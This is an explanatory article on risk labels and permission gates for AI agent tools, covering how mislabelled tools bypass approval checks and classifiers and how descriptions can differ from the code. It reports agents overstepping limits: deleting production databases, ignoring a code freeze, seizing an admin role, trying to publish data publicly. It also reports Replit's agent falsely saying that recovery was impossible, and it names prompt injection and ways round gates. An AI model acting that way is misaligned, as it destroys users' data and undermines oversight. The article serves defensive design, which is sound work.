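# Sensitive tools wrongly labelled safe for AI agents to run without approval

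## How a risk label decides whether a tool call is checked

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are functions that do things such as read a file, send an email or run a command. Many systems give each tool a risk label. They run calls to "safe" tools immediately, but have a person or an automatic checker review calls to other tools first. The label can be wrong in either direction, but the dangerous error is labelling a tool "safe" when it can delete records, spend money, run code or expose private data, because its calls then take effect unchecked.

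### Agents, tools and the permission gate

Definitions of an agent differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a tutorial for developers, defines an agent as a system with instructions, guardrails and access to tools that it uses to act on the user's behalf, which excludes a chatbot that only answers questions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine a language model with other components to call and run external tools. The second definition suits a discussion of labels better because it is the other components that run the tools.

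The model produces only text. To call a tool, it writes a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, such as `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that other software then runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The application that runs the model and forwards its calls is the host. The program that supplies the tools is the server, which may run on the same machine or as a remote service.

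Many hosts and servers connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a server lists its tools and the host calls them for the model. Each listed tool has a name, a description and an input schema, which defines the kinds of arguments the tool accepts. The server may add annotations, short statements about the tool's behaviour such as "read-only".

Every tool call passes through the host, so the host is the natural place to stop one. Under the architecture of the Model Context Protocol, the host enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorization decisions. It does this at the permission gate, which lets a call run, blocks it or sends it for approval. Whoever builds the host decides whether it has a gate and how strict the gate is. The protocol's specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that the host ask for confirmation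 of sensitive operations, but it does not require any particular form of interaction.

The gate uses a tool's risk label to decide which calls to check. Developers assign labels in different ways. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), a proposal for limiting which tools an agent can see, grades each tool low, medium or high. Tools that only read are low, and those that send, delete, share, pay or update are graded higher. *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, divides tools roughly by origin. Infrastructure tools bundled with the system run without asking, while servers that the user installs, and any tool that touches files or outside services, need consent for each call by default. An MCP annotation can also serve as a label. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) writes on its blog that confirmation prompts are the most common use of annotations, and that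 a host might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server.

### The path of one call

In a host with a gate, a call goes through these steps:

1. The host gives the model the user's request, together with the names, descriptions and input schemas of the available tools.
2. The model proposes a call by writing the name of a tool and its arguments. Nothing outside the conversation has changed yet.
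3. The host confirms that the request is well formed, and the gate looks up the label.
4. If the label is "safe", the host forwards the call to the server at once. This is automatic execution. If the label is "risky", the call waits until a person or a checking program has judged it.
5. The server runs the tool and returns a result. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model either proposes another call or answers the user.

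*CAGE* (2026) gives the same order for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent: the host validates the request, checks permissions and only then dispatches the tool. Execution stops during the wait in step 4. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the agent writes code and the host scans it for calls to sensitive tools. If the host finds one, it suspends execution until approval arrives. The task can continue after a refusal. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model replaces the human approver, the agent receives the refusal in place of a result, with an instruction to look for a safer approach.

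Working gates usually hold more than one rule, and their order matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common pattern in which rules that forbid calls come first, rules that allow them come second, and a person reviews the rest. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode first applies a fixed allowlist of tools that cannot modify state, along with any rules the user has added. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check. All other calls, including shell commands, web fetches and external tools, go to the classifier, the model that judges them. In both designs, the person or classifier checks only the calls that earlier rules neither allowed nor forbade.

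Checking every tool call would be simpler, but one drawback is speed. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who must approve every file write and every command cannot start a large task and walk away. *SemaClaw* goes further, holding that approval for every call would make an agent unusable. Some products still come close to requiring it. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that fell under a permissions policy, and they found no way to approve any of these actions in advance.

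The other problem is that people stop reading the prompts. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which users overwhelmed by prompts granted more than they should, and Anthropic's studies of Claude Code suggest the same. Asking for approval too often can therefore give less protection than asking seldom, which is the best argument for having a "safe" label at all. Vendors have acted on this argument. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

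### A support agent with eight tools

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a customer-support agent with eight tools, and an employee has given each tool one of two labels.

| Tool | What it does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `search_tickets` | Returns the text of matching support tickets, with personal details masked | safe |
| `read_customer` | Returns a customer's name, address and order history | risky |
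| `run_report` | Sends a query to the company's database and returns the answer | safe |
| `update_ticket` | Changes the status or text of one ticket | risky |
| `issue_refund` | Pays money back to a customer | risky |
| `send_email` | Sends a message to any address | risky |
| `export_file` | Writes data to a file and shares it by link | risky |
| `run_command` | Runs a command on the company's server | risky |

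Seven of these labels are defensible, though the one for `read_customer` is a little strict. The company called that tool risky because it exposes private data, but it changes nothing, and *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* would rate it low-risk. The label on `run_report` is wrong because the tool accepts any database query as text, and the database account it uses can write as well as read. Whoever set the label went by the tool's name, which suggests that it only reads data.

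Suppose a supervisor asks how many tickets came in last week. The model proposes a call to `run_report` with a query that counts them. The gate finds the label "safe", so the host forwards the call without asking for approval. The database returns 412, and the model gives the supervisor that number. The call was harmless, so an approval prompt would only have wasted the supervisor's time.

A week later the supervisor asks for the same figure without duplicates. The model proposes a query that deletes every ticket marked as a duplicate, so that a second query can count the rest. The gate again finds the label "safe", and the host forwards the call. The tickets are deleted, and the supervisor gets a correct number with no sign that any records are gone. This can happen without an attacker. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its model took initiative that the user had not intended,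 including deleting code branches after misreading an instruction and attempting migrations against a production database.

The model would have needed approval to close one duplicate through `update_ticket` or to fetch addresses through `read_customer`, because both tools are correctly labelled. But `run_report` is wrongly labelled safe, so the model could have used it to fetch the same addresses or delete hundreds of duplicates without approval.

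The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) includes a similar tool, `execute_sql`, among its sample definitions. It takes a region name and a plain-text database query. The input schema can be used to confirm that the query is text, but not to distinguish a count from a deletion. A label that covers the whole tool doesn't help, because the gate checks the label and ignores the query. The company can fix its own case by changing the label on `run_report` to "risky", so that the deletion waits for approval. Removing the database account's write permission would also stop the deletion, but would leave the customers' data exposed.

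### False safes, false alarms and other failures

The `run_report` label is a false safe, meaning that a sensitive tool or a harmful call is labelled "safe" and so skips the check. A false safe is easy to confuse with a weak check, in which a person or a classifier does review the call but judges it badly. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a weak check. A user asked a coding agent to run a project's migration command, and auto mode allowed it, but the command also dropped three tables from the database. When the researchers gave an approver a report of the command's effects, which showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, the approver had enough evidence to block it. The same report would not have stopped the deletion through `run_report`, because no approver was there to read it.

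A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two failures lie. Let *s* be the share of harmful calls that go through tools with a safe label, and *m* the share that the checker misses among the calls it receives. The share of harmful calls that run is then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*.

If 30% of harmful calls skip the check and the checker misses 10% of the others, 37% of harmful calls run. A perfect checker would lower that to 30%, and only better labels could lower it further.

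The classifier can therefore score well even if the permission gate as a whole works poorly. Anthropic defines its false-negative rate as the fraction of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through, so the rate excludes calls that never reach the classifier. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) counted both the calls that reached the classifier and those that didn't when they tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. More than a third of the actions that changed something bypassed the classifier as ordinary file edits, and the classifier missed most of the dangerous actions it did judge.

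Users of Claude Code can write their own allow rules, which let matching commands bypass the classifier, and many write broad ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands by June 2026. It found that 5% allowed any command outright and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives. Such a rule labels a tool as safe even though the tool can do nearly anything. When auto mode starts, Claude Code sets these rules aside so that the commands most capable of causing damage still go to the classifier. Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

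The opposite error is a false alarm, where a harmless tool or call is labelled "risky" and the gate needlessly checks or blocks it. If the company had labelled `search_tickets` risky, every search would have waited for a click. False alarms waste time and tire the people who approve calls, who then check the risky ones less carefully. Users can complain about false alarms because they have to answer each prompt, but a false safe produces no prompt to complain about. If user feedback is the only way labels get corrected, they will tend to drift towards "safe".

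*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) presents an audit that compares an agent's tool calls with a plan of the task. Many of its false alarms were plain lookups, so the researchers used the tools' descriptions to label which ones could skip the audit. Of 69 tools from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, they classed 44 as local reads, which skip all four of the audit's checks. The audit still covers the 24 tools that write or act outwardly and one that fetches web pages, since a web address can carry data out. The researchers reason that a read does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something, and the audit still covers those later steps. That holds as long as every tool labelled a local read only reads. If a tool such as `run_report` also wrote data but had a harmless-sounding name and description, it would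 be labelled a local read and its writes would go unchecked.

Two other failures can look like a false safe from outside, because in each a harmful call runs. The first is a system without a gate. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found designs ranging from essentially no safety controls to several layers of them, and Claude Code has a setting that turns off all permission prompts. If nothing acts on the label, correcting it has no effect, and the fix is to build a gate or restrict what the tools can do. The second is a person who approves a bad call. If `run_report` had been labelled correctly, the supervisor would have seen the deletion query but might still have clicked "approve" out of habit, or because they couldn't read a database query. In that case the gate would have worked, and the fix is to change how often the approval prompt appears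 and how clearly it describes what the call will do.

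## What a wrongly safe label lets an agent do, and how to limit it

The harm a tool wrongly labelled safe can do depends on what it can reach. Mislabelling a weather lookup tool exposes almost nothing, while mislabelling `run_report` exposes a company's database. To compare the two, the company has to work out the agent's effective access, which is everything the agent can read, change or send through calls that run without a check.

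### Working out effective access

The calculation takes four steps:

1. List the tools whose calls run automatically, whether because of a label, a built-in allowlist or a rule that a user added.
2. For each tool, find the credentials it uses, such as a database account, an access token or a cloud role.
3. Write down what those credentials permit, and strike out anything that the tool's own code rules out whatever the arguments.
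4. Take the union of the results.

Let *S* be the set of tools that run automatically. For each tool *t* in *S*, let *C*(*t*) be the set of actions its credentials permit, and let *F*(*t*) be the set of actions its code can perform with some choice of arguments. Effective access is the union of *C*(*t*) ∩ *F*(*t*) over every tool *t* in *S*.

A tool's code and its credential's permissions both limit what it can do, so two tools that share a credential can still differ greatly. Suppose `search_tickets` and `run_report` both connect through one database account that can read and write every table. The code of `search_tickets` only searches, and it masks personal details before returning anything. `run_report` passes any query it receives to the database, so the account's permissions are its only limit.

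| | `run_report` labelled risky | `run_report` labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that run automatically | `search_tickets` | `search_tickets`, `run_report` |
| The agent can read | Ticket text with personal details masked | Every table, including names, addresses and orders |
| The agent can change | Nothing | Any row in any table |
| The agent can send or pay | Nothing | Nothing directly |

With the access in the right-hand column, the "risky" labels on `read_customer` and `update_ticket` no longer protect anything. "Directly" matters in the last row because an agent may also be able to move money indirectly. If another program pays refunds by reading a table of approved ones, the agent can trigger a refund by adding a row to that table, without calling `issue_refund`. The list in step 3 should therefore include whatever other programs do in response to a change.

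Step 2 is easy to get wrong because an agent can use credentials that nobody meant to give it. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes how a coding agent deleted the production database of his company, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. A single request to the hosting provider removed the database and its volume-level backups. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent used a token it had found, and the company hadn't realized that the token allowed such a deletion. The Verge cautions that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account, and PocketOS eventually got its data back. For step 2, the incident shows that if one automatic tool can read a stored token and another can use it, the token's permissions are part of the agent's effective access.

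### Tools that make the other labels irrelevant

If the company had labelled `run_command` safe, the agent could run commands on the company's server without approval, with the permissions of some user account there. If the refund and email programs keep their passwords where that account can read them, a command could use those passwords to contact the payment or email service directly. The host would receive only a call to `run_command`, so the gate would not check the label on `issue_refund` or `send_email`. The agent could then issue refunds or send email without approval, even though those two tools are correctly labelled.

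Some tools that run code look much narrower than a shell. For example, a package manager's "run" command only starts a script defined in the project's files, but an agent that can edit those files can choose what the script does. In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code sets aside allow rules for these commands, among others, but keeps a rule that allows only a code formatter.

A tool that can edit the permission settings has the same effect with one extra step, because the agent can add a rule that allows its next call. The safety of an editing tool therefore depends on which files it can edit, and these should not include the permission settings. Anthropic instructs its auto mode classifier to block changes to the agent's own permission settings, and groups them with disabling logs as actions that weaken security.

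Settings can also come with someone else's files. InfoQ (2026) describes a project whose settings file defined a command that could run when Claude Code started, before the user had decided whether to trust the project. In effect, Claude Code treated the file as safe by default. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's decision before reading such settings.

Anyone reviewing labels should therefore start with the tools that run code or change settings, because correcting other labels achieves little while one of these tools is wrongly labelled safe.

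### Why an agent makes a harmful call

Effective access covers what an agent could do, but its actions depend on the calls the model proposes. Anthropic's threat model for auto mode gives four reasons a model might propose a harmful call.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. The support agent did this when it deleted duplicate tickets to get a clean count. Anthropic also counts the deleted remote branches and attempted production migrations from its internal log as overeager behavior, along with a third incident in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. In an example adapted from the log, a user made an ordinary request to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a deletion, although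 the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. For example, it may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or a colleague's branch for its own. Honest mistakes are hard to separate from overeagerness, since the branch deletion also began with a misunderstanding. In another example from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

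The third reason is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions that somebody planted in content it reads. A support agent is constantly exposed to this because strangers write the tickets that `search_tickets` returns. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tests every model for misalignment before release.

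The log is evidence that agents make harmful calls without any attacker, but it doesn't show how often they do, and it comes from one company's own coding work. Later incidents at the same company were larger. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed hundreds of GPUs' worth of training work. In another session, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped both attempts. If the tools had been wrongly labelled safe, the calls would have bypassed the classifier, whichever of the four reasons lay behind them.

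### How often harm gets through

A short formula shows what a missing check costs. Suppose a tool receives *n* calls a day, a fraction *p* of them are harmful, and a check catches a fraction *c* of the harmful ones. The expected number of harmful calls that take effect each day is

*n* × *p* × (1 − *c*).

Wrongly labelling a tool safe sets *c* to zero. If there are 500 calls a day and 1 in 5,000 is harmful, the formula gives 0.1 harmful calls getting through a day, or one every ten days. A check that catches 90% of harmful calls would reduce this to one every hundred days. If harmful calls arrive independently, the chance of at least one getting through in a 30-day month is 95% without the check and 26% with it.

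These inputs are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The harmful share varies with the model, the task and what the agent reads, so a company would have to estimate it from its own logs. Some evidence on the catch rate comes from Anthropic, which planted one dangerous command in the work of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. With the other inputs unchanged, a checker as good as those testers would let a harmful call through about every 12 days, and auto mode would do so about every 91 days. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also not protecting their own systems, so an engineer working on a live database may do better than 13.6%. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a person who checks every call catches 90% of the harmful ones.

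Multiplying the count of harmful calls by the average loss from one gives an expected loss, which can be compared with the time spent checking. If each check takes a person ten seconds, 500 checks take 83 minutes a day. At a 90% catch rate they prevent 0.09 harmful calls a day, so they are worth the time if the average harmful call takes more than about 15 hours of work to fix. At a 13.6% catch rate, the break-even point rises to about 102 hours. Restoring a few deleted tickets from last night's backup might take less than 15 hours, while dealing with a leak of every customer's address would probably take far more than 102.

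An average can hide how much the harm varies between calls. Anthropic grades harm from 0 to 10 when it reviews sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The average is also a poor guide to the risk from prompt injection, because an attacker can aim for the worst call available and repeat it. In that case, what the agent can effectively access matters more than how often it usually makes mistakes.

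Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage only grows as agents gain abilities and access. A correct label makes a failure less likely, but limiting the damage requires changes to the tools and their credentials.

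### The Replit deletion and the Kiro outage

Two well-known incidents show how hard it can be to tell a wrong label from other faults. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, the community for software companies that he founded. He was using Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing them, and its coding agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr's first-hand account, this removed 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. A code freeze was in force, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. It ran destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty, then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data.

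Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable.

The clearest fault was that the agent had too much authority. SaaStr explains that Replit apps then used one database for both development and live customer data, so an agent meant only to build the app could write to the live records. A gate was also missing, because the freeze existed only as instructions to the model, and SaaStr found that Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce it. Neither SaaStr nor Masad describes a risk label on database commands, so their accounts neither confirm nor rule out a wrong label. The common explanation that the agent "panicked" comes from the agent's own replies, which are weak evidence of why it acted.

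The second incident is disputed. In *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported for the Financial Times that a system used by customers of Amazon's cloud division went down for 13 hours in December 2025. Four unnamed people told him that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

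Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said a role (a set of cloud permissions) had been misconfigured, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. It also called the newspaper's report of a second event "entirely false".

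By Amazon's own account, then, the fault was that the role had too much authority. That doesn't really contradict the newspaper's sources, since a role can be too broad for months before anybody uses the extra permissions. The misconfigured role would have allowed the deletion, which Kiro would then have chosen to carry out.

It is harder to establish whether there was also a missing gate or a wrong label. A senior employee quoted by The Decoder said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. Yet an Amazon spokesperson, quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, said that Kiro asks for authorization before any action by default, and that users configure which actions it can take. If both statements are true, somebody may have approved the deletion or configured Kiro not to ask. Such a configuration would have worked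 as a false safe, but the public statements do not show which happened. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access but, as The Stack observed, did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

### Limits that hold even if the label is wrong

Replit's main fix doesn't depend on how tools are labelled. The company gave each app separate development and production databases, and according to its documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development one. A destructive command that runs there without approval damages test data.

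The company can apply the same idea to any tool by narrowing its credentials. For example, it could give `run_report` its own account with access only to the tables needed for reports. This takes work, because somebody has to find out what each tool needs, issue and renew a separate credential for it, and widen the permissions when a legitimate job fails. Handing that work to the agent is risky. Anthropic reports that when someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and the classifier stopped it.

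A read-only account would stop the deletion but leave every address readable. The company would also have to restrict the account to a view, a saved selection of data that leaves out the personal columns. Reports that need those columns will then fail, and a badly written query can still slow the database for everyone else.

Separate development and production databases are less convenient. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one user accepts the reasons for the split but finds it "a little annoying" during active development and asks how to go back. Someone replying suggests pointing the live app at the development database, which would restore the arrangement that exposed SaaStr's data. Because users can undo the split for convenience, it needs its own check.

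Sandboxing runs a program in an environment where it can reach only certain files and services. It suits tools such as `run_command`, whose possible actions nobody can list in advance. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nothing inside can leak them, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected route. But Anthropic also describes sandboxing as high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuration and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Forkast adds that security software on the host can't monitor what happens inside the sandbox, which corporate compliance teams have complained about. A sandbox also wouldn't have saved the tickets, because `run_report` needs access to the database and would have deleted them over that permitted connection.

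Network limits, which restrict where a tool can send data, matter most when a request looks legitimate. In a controlled test described by InfoQ, a phishing attack led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to fetch cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. An approval prompt would have gone to the employee who had been deceived, but a block on unknown destinations would have stopped the transfer.

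Restricting an agent's network access to permitted destinations means somebody has to maintain the list, and the list will keep blocking research tasks that need the open web. The list can also be too coarse. A company that stores its code on a public hosting site has to permit that site, and a filter that checks only the site's name can't distinguish the company's private repository from a public one.

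### Previews, holds and where undoing fails

Other limits change when an action becomes final. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, study tasks in which every tool call works but the outcome is wrong. In their example, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but they exceed the budget together. The agent cancels the hotel, and the user is left with a flight that can't be refunded.

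A preview would have avoided this. The agent could have asked for both prices through calls that book nothing, added them up and stopped. For `run_report`, a preview could count the rows that a query would delete before anything changes. But when a tool is wrongly labelled safe, no person reviews that count, so the preview protects the data only if the tool itself acts on it, for instance by blocking any query that would delete more than ten rows. A preview also requires an extra call, and conditions may change before the real one. Some actions can't be previewed. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent negotiating for a user can't learn how the other side will respond without making an offer.

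An expiring hold replaces the final action with a provisional one that lapses unless someone confirms it. A hotel might keep a room for an hour, and the support system might mark tickets as deleted for a week before erasing them. Holds delay legitimate work and tie up whatever they reserve. They can also mislead anyone who acts on them too early. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, one branch of a task reserves a meeting room and a second sends invitations that name it. The first branch then cancels the reservation, but the guests still have the invitations.

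Once an action is final, the only remaining option is a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund for a mistaken charge. This is the weakest of these limits because it can fail in several ways, but it is an attractive reason to label a tool safe because it doesn't delay legitimate calls.

In the simplest case, no full remedy exists, as with the flight. Backups can also be deleted along with the data. PocketOS lost its volume-level backups in the same request that deleted its database, so a company that relies on backups should keep them where the agent's credentials don't give access. It should also find out how to restore them without asking the agent, since Lemkin got his data back only by disregarding what Replit's agent had told him.

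Unknown outcomes are harder to handle. Suppose a payment call times out, and the agent can't tell whether the money has moved. Trofimov and Novikov consider what the agent could do next. If it pays again, the invoice may be paid twice. If it assumes success, the invoice may stay unpaid, and if it issues a refund, it may be returning money that never left. Waiting avoids all three errors but leaves the task unfinished. The payment service has to provide the solution. It could report the status of the first attempt, recognize and ignore a repeated request, or check that a payment exists before refunding it.

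Undoing an agent's action also doesn't reverse what people outside the system have already done in response. A supplier may start work on an offer before the agent withdraws it. Leaked data is the clearest example, because deleting a shared file doesn't remove the copies others have made. The only protection is to control who can see the agent's work before it is final.

The last difficulty is a task that needs several irreversible actions through different tools. If the system crashes after the first action, the agent may be unable to finish the rest or undo the first. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the host can't solve this alone, because the tools would have to support a shared procedure in which each prepares its action and none proceeds until all are ready. They argue from definitions and examples and leave formal proofs to later work.

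Few hosts can find out which of these protections a tool offers. The standard MCP annotations have no field for a preview, a hold or a compensating action, so developers have to check each tool individually. A tool can also be wrongly described as reversible. Trofimov and Novikov exclude that error from their model, along with other misclassified tools. Before a company labels `issue_refund` safe because it can reverse any refund, it should test a reversal after the customer has withdrawn the money.

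## Finding out what a tool does before labelling it

Developers can describe a tool wrongly, or barely describe it at all, so a label should rest on what the tool can actually do. To find that out, the company needs an inventory with one entry per tool. Each entry takes five steps:

1. Read the tool's name, description and input schema.
2. Read its code, including the functions that the code calls.
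3. List the credentials it uses and what they permit.
4. Run it in a test environment and compare the state before and after.
5. Record what remains unknown.

The company can stop early only if it finds that the tool is risky. If a developer describes a tool as deleting records, the company doesn't need to read the code to know that the tool's calls should be checked. A "safe" label requires all five steps, because each of the first four can miss something that another step would reveal.

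### Names, descriptions and input schemas

Names and descriptions are quick to read, and a program can search them for warning signs. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this on servers from the official MCP registry. Their program flagged a tool if its name contained a verb such as "delete" or "send" and didn't begin with a reading verb such as "get". It also flagged a tool if it was annotated as destructive, its description mentioned permanent effects, or its code asked for confirmation.

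The researchers measured what the program missed by having two language models list every tool in 40 code repositories and judge which were destructive. The program had flagged 54 of the 319 tools judged destructive. It had failed to find 131, and had found the other 134 but detected no warning sign in them. A longer list of verbs would catch more, but it would help little with `run_report`, whose name and description both suggest that it only reads data.

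Descriptions also tend to contain little about risk. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 1,856 tools, all of which had the required name, description and input schema. Only 325 had annotations, and only 7% of descriptions included explicit security guidance.

The input schema can be more informative because it limits what the agent can ask for. A field that accepts one of five report names restricts a tool far more than one that accepts any text. `run_report` takes its whole query as text, which should make a reviewer suspicious. But a strict schema doesn't rule out harm, since a tool that accepts only a customer number may still delete that customer's record.

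### How often descriptions differ from the code

Two large studies compared what developers write about their tools with what the code does. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description. Their program, DCIChecker, audited the other 17,030 and flagged 1,907 (11.2%) as inconsistent. The flagged tools came from 775 servers (35%).

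DCIChecker collects a tool's main function, any sensitive operations such as network requests, and the project's own functions that the main function calls, down to three levels. It then prompts a language model twice with the code and the tool's description, once to judge whether they agree and once to judge whether they conflict. If the two answers contradict each other, the model gets a third prompt with both explanations and makes a final decision.

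Using both prompts matters because the model tends to give the answer the prompt suggests. In a test on 400 real tools, the prompt about agreement caught only 47% of the mismatches when used on its own. The prompt about conflict, also used on its own, caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false.

Those 400 tools also served as the main test of DCIChecker. The researchers checked by hand 200 tools that it had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches. From these counts they report a precision of 96% (the share of flags that were right) and a recall of 97.5% (the share of mismatches that the program found).

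The recall figure is too high for tools in general, because flagged tools made up half of the sample but only 11% of all audited tools. If 5 in every 200 passed tools have a mismatched description, the 15,123 passed tools include about 378 of them. Recall then falls to about 83%, and the true share of mismatched descriptions rises to about 13%. These estimates are rough because they rest on only five errors.

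Mismatches also cluster on certain servers. Servers with three or more flagged tools were 8% of the total but had 60% of the flags, so finding one wrong description is a good reason to read the code of every other tool on that server.

The second study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), covered 10,240 servers in several programming languages and found substantial mismatches between code and documentation in roughly 13% of them. That is a share of servers, not tools, and the documentation was each project's README (its introductory page) and similar files, which can differ from the tool descriptions that the agent receives.

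The researchers' program, MCPDiff, starts from each function that no other function in the project calls, and follows the calls from there. A language model summarizes the features it finds in the code and those in the documentation. MCPDiff then turns the summaries into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and compares them to estimate how much of the code's functionality the documentation covers. Coverage between 40% and 80% is a "partial match", and anything lower is a "rare match". The study found 1,079 partial and 314 rare matches, together making up 13.6% of the servers.

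Li and colleagues report no test of MCPDiff's accuracy, and its method could err in both directions. It may count internal code as a hidden feature, because a function that nothing else calls isn't necessarily a tool that an agent can use. A server with nine documented features and one undocumented deletion feature would score about 90%, which would put it among the 3,544 servers that Li and colleagues call "mostly" matched, outside the 13%.

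Shi and colleagues found no suitable public version of MCPDiff, so they rebuilt it from the MCPDiff paper. Their rebuilt version found 90 of their 197 confirmed mismatches. The comparison favours DCIChecker because DCIChecker had flagged 192 of the 197 in the first place.

Popular servers can also have unreliable documentation. In Li and colleagues' data, 26 of the 105 servers with at least 1,000 GitHub stars were partial or rare matches.

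### Which mismatches produce a false safe

A wrong description causes a tool to be wrongly labelled safe only if it makes the tool look safer than it is. Suppose a developer describes a tool as searching local and cloud files, but it searches only local ones. The agent may fail at its task, but a "safe" label would still be correct. If the tool also uploads every search term to an outside server and the description doesn't mention it, anyone who trusts the description will label the tool safe by mistake.

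In the study by Shi and colleagues, the most common mismatch was a seemingly harmless one, in which the description promised features that the code lacked (35.4% of cases). Another 24.8% were undeclared side effects, which include hidden changes to stored data, outward transfers and heavy use of computing resources. The rest were undeclared functions, descriptions of a different task, and descriptions too vague to interpret precisely.

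These categories allow only a rough estimate of how many mismatches hide a write, a deletion or an outward transfer. Undeclared side effects account for about 473 tools, or 2.8% of those audited, and all mismatches other than missing features account for about 1,232, or 7.2%. Neither number is a strict limit. The lower one includes tools that only use a lot of resources, and the higher one leaves out tools that both lack a promised feature and hide a side effect, if the missing feature was the main mismatch, because the researchers counted each tool only under its main mismatch.

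A tool can be wrongly labelled safe when its description includes a safeguard that its code lacks. In one of the study's real cases, the developer described a trading tool as asking for the user's approval before it submits an order, but the code submits the order immediately. Another tool is described as running database queries "safely", but its code runs any query it receives and saves the changes, much as `run_report` does.

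A hidden write doesn't always lead to a wrong label. One tool in the study saves code to a file, as described, but also changes the file's permissions. A reviewer would probably have labelled it risky anyway because it writes files. The greater danger comes from tools whose descriptions sound harmless, such as a "local" PDF converter that uploads the document to an outside service.

MCPDiff ignores missing features, so its 13.6% covers only functions that the documentation leaves out. Li and colleagues don't divide those functions into reads and writes, so we can't work out the share of false safes from their figure. One of their examples is a server documented as a read-only GitHub integration whose code includes a function that updates user information. Another is a trading server whose documentation omits the functions that place and cancel orders. A false safe is less likely there if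 the agent's host receives those functions as tools, because a name such as `submit_order` shows what the tool does.

### Reading the code

Reviewers reading a tool's code should look for the worst call it permits, even if nobody expects the agent to make that call. Yao and colleagues classify a tool as destructive if even one possible call could permanently erase or replace data, send a message, transfer money or run any command it is given.

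Following a tool's calls inside its own project is usually manageable. Of 9,975 tools that Shi and colleagues traced, 63% called none of the project's other functions, and about 85% went no more than two layers deep. Calls that leave the project are harder to follow. At the study's three-layer limit, 43% of the further calls went to external libraries, where anyone who reads only the tool's own code can miss a write operation.

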